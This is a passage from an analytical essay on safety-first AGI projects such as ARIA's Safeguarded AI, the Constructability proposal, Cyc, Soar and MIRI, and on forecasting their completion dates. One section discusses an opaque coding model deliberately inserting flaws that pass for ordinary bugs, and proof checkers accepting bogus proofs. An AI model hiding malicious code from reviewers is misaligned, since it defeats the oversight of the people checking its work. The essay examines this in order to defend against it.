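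If AI companies supply the missing abilities, the remaining work on a safety-first system should go faster, but if countries will not wait for such a system, even a fast project may finish too late to matter. MIRI's leaders gave up their main research project partly because of this problem, but they did not expect AI companies to do the research for them.

The phase was cancelled before anyone attempted it, so forecasters cannot treat it like a missed deadline, which usually shows that a task was harder than its planners thought. They also cannot treat it as evidence that the work would have finished on time.

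### Good management or a lost goal?

The cancellation looks sensible as a decision about public money. ARIA avoided spending £18 million over two years on abilities it expected to get from others, and acted before anyone had signed a contract. The tools remain useful whoever builds the AI. The turn to cybersecurity also has a basis in the original framework, since Dalrymple and colleagues had recommended quick partial successes and singled out protecting critical infrastructure. Ammann argues that this protection has become more urgent as AI gets better at attacking computer systems.

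But the programme has dropped its original goal. In 2024, success meant an AI system with a safety guarantee outperforming existing methods in a physical industry, in a use worth billions of pounds. In its second thesis, the programme aims for "credible proof points" by the end of 2027 and expects the most important applications to come later from other people. It still lists energy and transport as areas to move into as the tools mature, but gives no dates. It will be harder for an outsider to judge whether a proof point is credible enough than it would have been to check whether a grid company was using the system in 2028.

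Stopping the machine-learning phase changed only who would supply a component, but dropping the industrial round shifted the programme's goal towards verified software, which ARIA had earlier ruled out. ARIA excluded it from the 2024 call for applications because the AI community already considered it possible and valuable, while ARIA's mission was to change people's minds about what is possible. Ammann herself cites a US military programme in which verified software, including software on a crewed helicopter, withstood determined attacks. She hopes to change the scale of verification, now that AI can do much of the work of writing proofs.

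The critics' main objection is also weakest for software. The 2024 call noted that a program's specification already implies most of the world model it needs, so there is less of the outside world to model incorrectly. That improves the programme's chances of producing results by the end of 2027. For the same reason, success with software would be weak evidence that anyone can guarantee the behaviour of an AI running a power grid.

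## Constructability: having AI write the safe system as plain code

Constructability is a 2024 proposal to have AI models write a capable AI system as ordinary, readable code. It would replace a neural network that nobody understands with a program that people can read, whereas ARIA's gatekeeper would let the network do the work and check its plans. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon worked on the idea at the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation. They called it speculative and gave no date beyond "the near future".

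The proposal also leads to the most serious objection to learning from old projects. People wrote Cyc's assertions and Soar's rules by hand. If the projects were slow because of that labour, and AI can now do the same work in days, then their record is weak evidence of how long a new project would take. Results from 2025 and 2026 allow at least a partial test of this objection.

### Changing an AI one pull request at a time

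Instead of training a neural network, Segerie and Gédéon would have an AI model submit pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, laid out line by line so that others can accept or reject it. Here is an invented one for a robot that loads a dishwasher, with a plus sign marking each new line:

```
  def grip_force(item):
+     if item.material == "glass":
+         return 2
      return 5
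```

A reviewer can see that the robot will hold glass more gently and will treat everything else as before. If it starts dropping glasses, the project's history shows which change caused it, and a programmer can undo that change without retraining anything.

The whole process would go roughly like this:

1. Developers confine a powerful coding model, itself an opaque neural network, to a laboratory.
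2. The model proposes a change to the plain-code system.
3. Other AI models review the change and write tests for it, and people audit the code.
4. Developers try the new version in a simulated world.
5. They release only the audited code, without any dangerous skills, and it does not keep learning after release.

The ban on later learning avoids the problem with Soar, whose learned rules can invalidate a proof about the original ones. But it removes an ability that most people would expect an AGI to have. Despite the word "AGIs" in their subtitle, Segerie and Gédéon mainly want many narrow programs that work together, such as a household robot with one function for washing dishes and another for walking the dog. They think a fully autonomous AGI would be too dangerous even if people could read its code.

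Segerie and Gédéon listed possible results in the comments, from a program that screens job applications without using protected characteristics to a readable equivalent of GPT-7, a model that did not exist. Under the audit questions, this is a goal with no date and no single completion criterion. The plan also needs an international agreement to keep powerful AI inside laboratories, which they admitted "seems very unstable".

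### What Stockfish shows about readable code

Their main evidence that this could work is Stockfish, a chess program that plays better than any person and used no deep learning before 2020. Its developers propose changes, and an automatic system tests each one. Between versions 1.0 and 10, its Elo rating rose from 2748 to 3528 while the code stayed at about 14,000 lines, which shows that a readable program can improve a lot without getting much longer. With a gap of 780 points, the later version should score about 99 percent against the earlier one.

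Chess is an unusually favourable case because its rules are exact and a computer can play thousands of games to test whether a change helped. Nobody has a comparable test for good judgement. Stockfish's developers also added a neural network in 2020, which suggests that hand-written code was no longer the best way to improve the engine.

Segerie and Gédéon acknowledged that people had not solved Go, or object recognition in ordinary photographs, without deep learning. They thought this might be because human programmers are slow. IBM's Watson, which beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, took about 15 people five years. They quoted a forecast that the developer of a leading model in 2030 will have enough computing power for 1.8 million years of human work. That is 900 times the labour that went into Cyc.

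They also estimated how large a mind written in readable code might be. Someone who learned a new concept every minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code per concept, that makes 100 million lines, about the size they give for Apple's macOS.

All this assumes that a mind can be divided into parts that people can read. If general, humanlike ability requires one densely connected network, it can't be written as plain code. Segerie and Gédéon called this assumption the central crux and did not claim to have settled it. The example of Stockfish doesn't settle it either, because Stockfish only plays chess.

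### A prototype that recognises daisies

They built a small prototype to see whether a system made of separate parts could recognise flowers, mostly daisies, in photographs. The prototype was a hybrid that used tiny neural networks in place of plain code. Separate networks learned to recognise petals, the central disk, leaves and stems, each with about 90 percent accuracy. A network with only 25 parameters combined the petal and disk detectors into a flower-head detector that was 85 percent accurate.

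The complete system classified 76 percent of the images correctly, on a set where guessing would score 50 percent. An ordinary network of similar size scored 92 percent, making a third as many errors. But when Segerie and Gédéon replaced the system's petal detector with one they had trained separately, accuracy did not noticeably drop. This matters for review because people could repair or replace one part without rebuilding the others.

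The prototype is weaker evidence about whether AI can build the system. Segerie and Gédéon wanted AI models to sort the image fragments into petals, leaves and so on, but did it by hand because the models were too unreliable. Current models would probably be reliable enough. The prototype's reported results also did not include the loop of pull requests, which was the main idea.

One commenter asked for a demonstration with text instead of images, such as rebuilding a small model that writes children's stories. That would have been a better test of the central question, since language is where neural networks have most clearly beaten hand-written systems such as Cyc. Another commenter thought AI companies already planned something similar, because they intend to use a confined AI to work out what to do next. The authors replied that constructability would produce many specialised systems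 whose interactions people can follow. To make a Go player, for instance, an existing Go program would flag the losing moves, a language model would explain the better ones, and another model would turn each explanation into code. The resulting system would be different from what the companies plan to build, but the method works only if each explanation captures why the move was good.

### What careful construction used to cost

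The best historical figures for building software this carefully come from seL4. It is a kernel, the core of an operating system, where any bug can potentially cause unlimited damage. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, describe how they proved that its C code always does what a formal specification says. They use a short example to explain why testing was not enough:

```
if (x < y) z = x/y; else z = y/x;
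```

Testing this program with x = 4, y = 2 and then with x = 8, y = 16 runs every part of it without an error. But the program still divides by zero and fails when x = 0 and y = -1, or when x = -1 and y = 0. A proof has to cover every possible input, including these.

The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the labour was as follows:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Specification, prototype, C code and testing | 2.5 |
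| General tools and libraries for the proof | 9 |
| Proof of seL4 itself | 11 |

The proof took about eight times as much work as everything else. The team's website, Trustworthy Systems, gives the total as about 25 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected a similar kernel to take only eight person-years because the tools now existed. Even at that rate, 100 million lines would take about 92,000 person-years, or 46 times the labour that went into Cyc.

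The effort did improve the kernel. The first stage of the proof led to about 500 changes to the specifications, roughly half of them related to bugs. The second stage exposed 160 bugs in the C code, only 16 of which the team had also found in other ways. But later changes could take a lot of work to verify, which matters for a constructability project because its code would change constantly. One new feature affected less than 5 percent of the kernel's code, yet re-verification took about a person-year because the feature broke assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on.

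Segerie and Gédéon wanted to avoid this effort by asking only for readable code, which they expected to be "orders of magnitude easier" than proof. That was a reasonable compromise when they wrote, but AI has since made proof much easier.

### Proofs in days, and rules for Soar

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of AI agents wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days in 2026. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, but formalising it, or writing out every step so that a computer can check it, was expected to take years. The agents wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language for such proofs, with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher.

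The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* compares this with the work of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has £1 million over five years to formalise the theorem. The AI's output would have cost about $300,000 at public prices. The projects are not quite equivalent, because Buzzard also promised to contribute to a shared library and to make the modern proof easy for people to explore.

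The time has since fallen further. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) reports that 1,000 agents running a newer model reproduced the result. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the time as 30 hours. The team was much larger, so the total work may not have fallen as much.

The company Axiom Math took on an even larger proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 human contributors. If all 31 had worked full time for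 the 24 days, they would have spent about two person-years, not counting earlier work on the company's tools. The seL4 proof has 200,000 lines, less than 1/200 as many. Line counts in different proof languages are hard to compare, but style alone cannot explain such a large gap.

The agents did more than copy. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where the proof had to depart from the published record, and had to work around a faulty argument. AI can also succeed when there is no proof to follow. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues cite OpenAI's solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026). They say the formal version leaves little doubt that the solution is correct, even though people can hardly understand the written version.

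In the two big formalisations, people already knew exactly what they wanted to prove. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and Anthropic used a program to confirm that its version matched the one in Lean's standard library. The agents could also divide the work into thousands of smaller statements that Lean could check. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of the project. They succeeded after switching to a platform that kept a map of these statements, but nobody has such a map for building a mind.

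AI can write symbolic rules too. *NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had language models write Soar rules for 100 puzzles about measuring water with jugs. A model wrote rules from an English description of each puzzle, Soar ran them, and the model used the record of the run to suggest improvements.

| Source of the rules | Puzzles solved | Average steps when solved |
|---|---|---|
| A person, basic rules only | 84% | 27,019 |
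| Model without an example | 0% | None |
| Model with one example | 55–66% | About 20,500 |
| Model with an example, reference material and feedback | 86–91% | 14–16 |

The shortest possible solutions average about 8 steps, so the best AI-written rules were fairly efficient. In one puzzle, the model came up with rules that predict the result of each action and avoid returning to an earlier situation. The comparison with human work is weak, because the hand-written rules were deliberately simple and an expert could have done much better. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may not need an example. As with the proofs, the goal was exact, and running the rules in Soar could show at once whether they had reached it.

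### Work that AI has not clearly made cheaper

The seL4 figures give a rough idea of how much labour AI might save. If AI had written the C code and the whole proof without human help, people would still have spent 28 person-months on the specification and prototype, about 10 percent of the original labour. AI could write much of the prototype too, but someone would still have to decide what the kernel should do.

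Stating the goal correctly is harder for a general AI than for a kernel. Klein and colleagues proved that the seL4 kernel is correct, but they did not call it secure for every purpose, because "secure" would first need a formal definition that depends on how people use the system. Mistakes in stating the goal happen even in mathematics. Avigad and colleagues report that in a large collection of results from OpenAI, many of the formal statements differ from the prose versions, sometimes significantly, so the computer may have checked a proof of something other than what the reader thinks. Mathematicians can find such errors by comparing the two versions, but nobody has a correct definition of "safe" to compare with a formal definition of AI safety.

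It is also not clear that AI has made it easy to find a design that produces general intelligence. AI could probably write Cyc's assertions for far less than the nearly $7 each that they cost on average, but Cyc's staff had already entered many more than Lenat thought necessary, and the learning he expected did not follow. Soar's developers did not know in 1987 that they would need three further kinds of memory and learning, and having more programmers would not have helped them find out.

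Cheap labour could still help a lot by letting a team abandon bad designs sooner. Webmind's developers took more than three years to learn that their system was far too slow, and AI agents might build a similar system in weeks. This is probably the best argument that a new project would be faster than the old ones, though the team would still need a way to tell which designs were closer to general intelligence.

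People also have to review what AI writes. Suppose a reviewer can properly check 200 lines of code an hour. Reading 100 million lines once would then take 250 person-years, an eighth of the labour that went into Cyc. A large project could supply that much labour, but the reviewers would have to return to the code after every change, and they could not tell how thousands of parts will interact by reading each one separately.

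Software companies already have trouble keeping up with reviewing AI-written code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that writing code with AI had added to reviewers' work. Those who used AI to review code did not report less difficulty keeping up. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a smaller survey in which only 26 percent of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored that survey, so it had an interest in the result.

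Mathematicians have the same problem. The Next Web reports that Lean's main library has about 3,000 pull requests waiting and does not accept reviews by AI. Avigad and colleagues describe a team that tried to clean up an AI-written proof, decided the cleanup wasn't worth the effort, and started again with AI's help. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents 16 million lines as a library that others can reuse, which may show the problem is temporary. But Axiom released it only in November 2026, so it is too early to tell.

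One commenter on the proposal thought that a project with many contributors, whether people or AI models, would need something like a market to organise them. Someone asked in reply whether the aim was a more varied set of reviewers, and worried that weaker reviewers might make the system less safe.

### When the builder is itself opaque

The opaque model that writes the code could introduce a flaw by mistake or on purpose. The usual reply, as with Dalrymple's gatekeeper, is that people can check the output without trusting the model. Such checking works well for proofs.

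But the program that checks a proof can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a bug in Lean, since fixed, that made it accept a very short, bogus proof of the theorem. Buzzard looked for tricks of this kind in Anthropic's proof. He had an AI agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, inspected the hundred or so lines it found, and concluded that cheating was extremely unlikely. Developers can reduce the risk further by using a second, independent checker, which Klein and colleagues thought would need only a few hundred lines of code.

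Plain code without a proof is much harder to trust. One commenter on the proposal pointed to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent. The commenter argued that because the malicious part can pass for an ordinary mistake, reviewers have to exclude all bugs to exclude it. The commenter thought strict style rules might make this possible, such as requiring every loop to have a limit that a program can confirm in advance.

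Segerie and Gédéon set aside the problem of a deeply deceptive model as a working hypothesis, because they thought people overestimated it. The only defence they knew of for a general superhuman system was formal proof inside a very large simulation, as in Dalrymple's plan. As proofs become easier to produce, developers could compromise by requiring the coding model to formally verify the most dangerous parts of the program and having people review the rest. ARIA's programme now relies on the same trend for its verified software. The developers would still have to decide which parts are dangerous and what each part must never do.

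## What the seven cases share and where they differ

| | Start | First dated target | Completion criterion | Status at that date | Major pivots | Main funders | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyc** | 1984 | 1993: encode an encyclopedia | Learns mostly by reading | Dropped by 1990; learning by reading, due in 1995, also missed | Contract work from 1996; "done" as a product in 2016 | Technology companies, US agencies, commercial customers | Still on sale in 2025; criterion unmet |
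| **Soar** | Early 1980s | None for general intelligence | Handles the full range of tasks | Not applicable | Brief move to a brain-based design in 2006 | US military | In research use |
| **ACT-R** | 1976 | None | One precise theory of human thinking | Not applicable | None in its main aim | US military, education agencies | In research use |
| **OpenCog** | 2008 | 2011: simple conversation | Human-level AGI, due by 2021 | Conversation rescheduled; human level also missed | Rebuilt as Hyperon from about 2020 | Goertzel's companies, Hong Kong government | Hyperon in development |
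| **MIRI** | 2000 | 2010: smarter-than-human AI | At first, a working AI; later, a theory of safe AI | Goal dropped about 2003 | Safety in 2003, new foundations in 2017, campaigning in 2023 | Private donors | Campaigning for a halt |
| **Safeguarded AI** | 2024 | End of 2027: industrial products or pilots | Beats existing methods in industry, with a guarantee | Date not reached; goal replaced | Machine learning cancelled in 2025; then cybersecurity | UK government | Running until the end of 2027 |
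| **Constructability** | 2024 | None | No single one | Not applicable | None | No dedicated funder named | Proposal with a small prototype |

The leaders of four of the seven projects set a date for a main goal. Cyc's and OpenCog's leaders each missed at least one of these dates, while MIRI and ARIA replaced their goals before the dates arrived. The other three projects never set a date. The projects that are "still active" are also in very different situations. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) describes Soar as continuing to evolve gradually, while MIRI has mostly stopped doing the research it once hoped to finish.

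Several explanations for the delays recur across the cases. Some explain why the work was slow, and others explain only why its leaders expected it to be quick.

### Counting the wrong thing

Cyc's staff counted assertions, and OpenCog's leaders estimated how much of the design they had coded. Either number could rise without the system becoming more intelligent. Goertzel knew that progress was hard to measure. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) describes a practical goal that he and eleven other researchers proposed for measuring it. An earlier workshop had listed fourteen broad areas of ability, from perception to building things. In their draft proposal, Goertzel and Yu said OpenCog would handle everything on this list, "at least in a simplistic way", after four years, but they did not say how well it would have to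 do to pass.

Soar fits this explanation only partly. Laird's scorecard lists abilities, which are close to the project's goal, but a few good demonstrations can be enough for a "yes". ACT-R does not fit, because the theory's purpose is to predict how people perform. ARIA's original criterion, outperforming existing methods in a real industry, was also closely tied to its goal. MIRI had no unit of progress, and constructability has not advanced far enough to need one.

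A poor measure makes a forecast unreliable but does not by itself slow a project. It helps explain why Lenat expected Cyc to be learning by 1995, but not why Cyc still wasn't learning decades later.

### Changed goals and fresh starts

The leaders of Cyc and MIRI changed their completion criteria because they had changed their minds about the problem, while ARIA changed its criteria in response to other people's progress. Goertzel, by contrast, kept OpenCog's goal of human-level AGI and still missed the target date. Soar and ACT-R have kept their main aims for more than forty years without completing the work.

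Rewrites set OpenCog back the most, because Hyperon followed Webmind's earlier rewrites. Cyc's staff had to re-enter knowledge by hand when they changed its language. Soar and ACT-R also went through many versions, but their developers kept the basic cycle of matching rules and acting on them rather than starting again each time. MIRI started again in 2017, but it began a new line of research rather than rewriting the code for an old one. Safeguarded AI and constructability are too young to test this explanation.

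It is hard to tell from outside what abilities a project loses in a rewrite. In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) found that developers of long-running architectures often documented such changes badly. Kotseruba and Tsotsos generally assumed that the latest version kept all the abilities of earlier ones unless they saw evidence otherwise. A survey can therefore still list an ability that a project has lost.

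### Customers and outside tests

Customers clearly redirected Cyc, and to some extent OpenCog. Besides the work on games and robots, people used OpenCog to classify text, analyse financial data and suggest biological hypotheses from medical papers. Customers had a mixed effect on Soar. Its developers spent years on knowledge that only a military pilot needs, but connecting Soar to a flight simulator also gave it an ability it lacked in 1987. ACT-R's sponsors mostly shared its researchers' goals.

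MIRI is a good test of this explanation because it had no customers and its donors let the staff choose the research. Its main project still failed. Safeguarded AI also has no paying customers, although its government funder changed the plan. Having no customers may save time, but MIRI's experience shows that it doesn't solve the research problem.

Of the seven cases, Cyc is the clearest example of a project that lacked outside tests. Stanford Magazine calls Vaughan Pratt one of the few independent experts to have questioned the system. After a short session with it in 1994, he thought its knowledge and reasoning fell short of the claims made for it. Even Wolfram, who calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment", never managed to use it.

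OpenCog's developers did plan to use an outside measure. *Creating Robots with Toddler-Level Intelligence*, a plan for work beginning in May 2013, schedules an initial evaluation within six months on the vocabulary part of the WPPSI, an intelligence test for young children. Outsiders could have interpreted a test score much more easily than a percentage of the design.

MIRI kept most of its later results private, and Laird evaluated Soar himself. ACT-R had the most outside testing, but that did not make a complete theory of the mind quick to build. ARIA plans to have an outside partner attack the software it funds, while "Constructability" tested its own prototype.

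### A rival that moved faster

Progress in neural networks changed the plans of two safety-first efforts. ARIA cancelled research that it expected AI companies to do anyway, and MIRI's leaders stopped their main project partly because they thought AGI would arrive too soon. The same progress helps constructability, which would use neural networks to write the code.

This explanation works less well for the older projects. Cyc missed its 1995 target long before language models could handle ordinary English. OpenCog's developers rescheduled their simplest milestone in 2011, a year before neural networks transformed image recognition. Soar's developers now use language models as a source of knowledge, and ACT-R's main aim is to explain how people think, so a machine that works differently does not replace it. Competition may have discouraged funders and recruits in later years, but something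 else must have caused the early delays.

### Money, design, or a goal of unknown size

Money was evidently not sufficient, and the lack of it does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Webmind and Michigan's work on a brain-based successor to Soar did stop when the money ran out. But Cyc spent $200 million without learning to read unaided, MIRI ended its main research project when it felt financially secure, and ARIA cancelled an award that it had the money to pay.

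That does not show that OpenCog had enough money. Cyc needed people to write assertions, while OpenCog needed programmers and fast computers to find out whether its parts could work together. A fair test would give the same design two different budgets, and none of the seven cases provides one. SingularityNET's token sale comes closest, but only part of that money could have gone to AGI research.

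If the designs were mistaken, a project should have been able to carry out much of its plan and still fail. Cyc fits this well, because its staff wrote far more than Lenat's 1986 estimate required and the expected learning did not follow. Builders of more successful systems should also have had little use for the old designs, but the evidence on this is mixed. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compares ten older architectures, including Soar and ACT-R, with eight general frameworks for AI agents and 42 more specialised systems. It finds that modern agents already have substantial parts of the old mechanisms for managing memory, recovering from failures and learning skills, though developers often arrived at these independently.

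No system in the review had Soar's full sequence of impasse, subgoal and learned rule. Fan and Lan measured how closely the mechanisms matched, not whether they improve performance, and did not claim that independent coders would agree with their ratings. Still, so many later developers would be unlikely to reinvent parts of these architectures if their general layout were worthless.

A narrower explanation is that the older systems had a reasonable layout but the wrong source of knowledge. Language-model agents get most of their knowledge from training. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) gives two reasons why the older systems lost popularity: they needed many rules written in advance, and they worked only where people could describe the situation in logic. Dalrymple cites a similar argument by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who wrote that people should not build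 their own ways of thinking about the world into AI, "as their complexity is endless". This is a strong objection to Cyc, but it explains OpenCog less well, because Goertzel wanted that system to learn most of its knowledge from experience and it fell short too.

The remaining possibility is that nobody could have known in advance how large the goal was. If so, estimates of the remaining work should have changed substantially as people learned more, and the original plans should have lacked important parts. Both happened. Lenat's estimate of how much knowledge Cyc needed rose and fell by a factor of a hundred. Soar's developers later added kinds of memory that its founders had left out, and Anderson's group added perception and movement years after the first version of its theory. MIRI's researchers were still trying to state their problem precisely. Lenat also had little to compare his project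 with. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, calls him the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work.

This explanation fits the most cases, but it is also the easiest to apply in hindsight, since almost any overrun can show that a goal was larger than expected. It can be tested in one way. If the forecasters simply didn't know how large the goal was, some of them should have finished early, and none did. They were probably optimistic as well, perhaps because people who expect a project to take a century seldom start it or find a funder. The sample is too small to prove this. Dalrymple erred in the other direction by underestimating AI progress, but he was forecasting other people's work.

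Not knowing the size of the task also makes the other explanations harder to test. Nobody can say whether $3 million would have been enough for OpenCog's toddler without knowing what remained to be invented, and a sound but half-finished design can look much like a mistaken one. The evidence on Cyc points to both a mistaken theory of learning and a badly underestimated task, but it is unclear from OpenCog's record whether the project fell short because it lacked money or because its design was faulty.

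### The projects that disappeared

Cyc, Soar and ACT-R are well known partly because they lasted. Most attempts to build a mind left much less of a record, so the famous ones are a poor guide to how such projects usually turn out.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos tried to look beyond the dozen architectures usually discussed. Of the 84 cognitive architectures they examined, 49, or 58 percent, were active in 2016. To be included, an architecture generally needed working software, at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed papers, which excluded many of the weakest projects. They put the total number of architectures at around 300, with at least a third active. If exactly 100 of the 300 were active, then only 51 of the 216 outside their survey were, or 24 percent. The total is a rough estimate, but it suggests that even a deliberately broad survey overstates how often projects survive.

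The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research organisation, measured this more directly by following projects over time. Its *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 active AGI projects, including Cyc, Soar, ACT-R and OpenCog. Of the 45 projects in the institute's 2017 survey, 12 had become inactive, so 73 percent were still active after three years.

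They also searched more widely and found 25 projects that were active at the time of the 2017 survey but missing from it. Of these, 24 were still active in 2020. A project that is still updating its website is much easier to find than one that stopped, so this does not mean that obscure projects are unusually durable. Including the extra projects raises the survival rate from 73 to 81 percent, but the original figure is probably closer to the truth because the institute chose those projects before anyone knew which would last.

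If projects kept disappearing at that rate, fewer than 2 in 100 would last forty years. The real rate surely varies, and young projects probably fail more often than established ones. Even so, a new safety-first project is much more likely to stop within a few decades than to last as long as Soar.

Both surveys used lenient tests of whether a project was active, and neither test required progress towards general intelligence. Kotseruba and Tsotsos counted an architecture as active if its developers had published a paper, changed its code or updated its website within a year. Fitzgerald and colleagues accepted any visible update in three years, even from a project that had since disbanded.

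A project at Singapore's national defence laboratory became inactive when its leader left, which is a risk for any small team that depends on one person's ideas. One project's failure can also delay another. DeSTIN, which also stopped, was supposed to handle vision in OpenCog's toddler. But the work on a stopped project isn't always wasted. Alexey Potapov, who helped lead the inactive project AIDEUS, went on to help design Hyperon's programming language.

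Researchers disagree about which projects belong in the comparison. Kotseruba and Tsotsos count Soar, ACT-R and OpenCog's design among the few that explicitly pursue AGI, although Anderson built ACT-R mainly to explain human thinking. They say that Cyc makes no claims about general intelligence, but Lenat repeatedly predicted that it would learn for itself and do research. A forecaster who followed their classification would keep ACT-R, which had no deadline for AGI, and drop Cyc, which has some of the clearest missed dates.

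Both surveys also leave out most work on deep learning, which uses large neural networks with many layers. Kotseruba and Tsotsos thought it mainly solved practical problems and did not offer a unified framework for intelligence. Fitzgerald and colleagues included companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind that said they were trying to build AGI, but there were too many other deep-learning projects to examine individually. The counts therefore provide little evidence about the method that has since advanced fastest.

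### Neural networks were late too

In July 1958, the New York Times reported on the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt had developed with US Navy funding. The article predicted that later versions would recognise people, call out their names and instantly translate speech into another language. Neural networks can now do all of this, but it took more than half a century.

In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their book *Perceptrons* that the simplest neural networks have serious limits, and for years most AI researchers preferred symbolic methods. Many of them switched to neural networks because one clearly won an image-recognition contest in 2012. That was 54 years after the newspaper article, longer than Cyc, Soar or ACT-R has existed. Specialists still disagreed about how far neural networks could go. In 2016 Kotseruba and Tsotsos expected deep learning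 to play "some role" in future cognitive architectures, and in 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues described a continuing dispute over whether it could lead to AGI.

Missed forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a method can never work. By 1990, neural networks had three decades of unfulfilled promises behind them, but much of what they lacked was computing power and data rather than a better design. The same could be true of a symbolic system that seems to have failed.

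But people remember neural networks because they succeeded. Many other methods missed their forecasts and never recovered, so the history of neural networks shows that a late success is possible but not that it is likely.

Progress also depends on which resource a method lacks. Neural networks improved greatly when computers became faster, and the computer industry paid for most of that progress. Cyc's developers had the same faster computers for four decades, but they still needed people to write down knowledge. If AI can now do that writing, symbolic projects may soon have the resource they lacked, though it is too early to say whether cheap labour would help symbolic AI as much as cheap computing helped neural networks.

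Neural networks also counted as successful when they worked well enough to publish or sell, even if their developers did not yet understand them, and a safety-first project cannot accept that standard.

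## Estimating a completion date from this record

If a team announces that it will finish a safety-first architecture in ten years, the seven cases are a good reason to doubt the date, but it is hard to say how much later to expect the result. Forecasters usually correct optimistic schedules by looking at how long similar projects took. That method doesn't work properly here because none of the older projects has built an AGI.

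### Why people expect to finish early

The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go to plan, held by someone who knows that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing a thesis and asked when they would hand it in. The students took 55.5 days on average. They had predicted:

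| Question | Average prediction | Students who finished by their own date |
|---|---|---|
| If everything goes as well as it possibly could | 27.4 days | 11% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 30% |
| If everything goes as poorly as it possibly could | 48.6 days | 49% |

Even the students' worst-case estimates were slightly too optimistic on average. The predictions were still informative, because students who named a later date tended to finish later. Multiplying every best estimate by 1.6 would have made the estimates about right on average.

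In later experiments, Buehler and colleagues asked people to think aloud as they made predictions. Most talked about their plans and seldom mentioned how long earlier tasks had taken. When the researchers asked about past delays, people blamed outside events that were unlikely to happen again. The bias disappeared when people had to connect their past experience to the new prediction.

If someone says that Cyc was slow because people had to write the rules, and that AI can now write them, they are also explaining why an old delay won't recur. The explanation may be correct, but people nearly always have such an explanation, so a forecaster should ask for evidence from the new project. Outsiders can err in the other direction, as in the last of the experiments, where observers overestimated how long other people would take.

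Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, adds that planners competing for money sometimes deliberately understate costs so that their project wins. A funder usually can't tell these planners from honest optimists, but can correct both groups' schedules in the same way.

### Using other projects to correct a schedule

The correction is called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster finds past projects similar to the new one, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. The class has to be large enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.

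Flyvbjerg illustrates the method with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once helped to write a school curriculum in Israel. The team's members guessed that the work would take 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum. The expert had known about the other teams but had not thought of them when making the original guess.

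For software, we have better data than one person's memory. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compared the actual and estimated costs of 4,677 information technology projects. The median project cost what its planners expected, but on average projects cost 1.8 times their estimates, because a few ran far over budget. According to the group's *Author's clarification* (2023), 495 projects, or about 11 percent, cost more than double their estimates.

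Schedules follow a similar pattern. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Overspend?*, found that the typical public-sector IT project took 24 percent longer than expected. The 2022 study also had schedules for 962 projects and fitted a curve to those that ran at least 8 percent late:

```
share taking more than x times the planned time = (x / 1.08)^-2.3
```

On this curve, 24 percent of the late projects took more than twice as long as planned, and 3 percent took more than five times as long. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that linked components cause the extreme cases, because a fault in one can spread to everything that depends on it. They simulated projects with 300 components, gave one component in each a random overrun, and got a similar distribution of costs. If they are right, a design like OpenCog's, in which every part is supposed to help the others, is especially at risk of a very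 long delay.

A 24 percent overrun would turn a ten-year plan into one of a little over twelve years, which is almost certainly too optimistic for a safety-first architecture. The public-sector projects lasted 35 months on average, and their planners mostly knew that such systems could be built. Flyvbjerg warns that choosing a reference class is harder for unfamiliar technology. Yudkowsky, who once expected to build an AI by 2008, later recommended the method in his essay *Planning Fallacy*, but only for work "broadly similar" to earlier projects. Cyc, Soar, ACT-R and OpenCog resemble a safety-first architecture much more than a payroll system does, but they have no completion times to put in a distribution.

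### What an unfinished project can show

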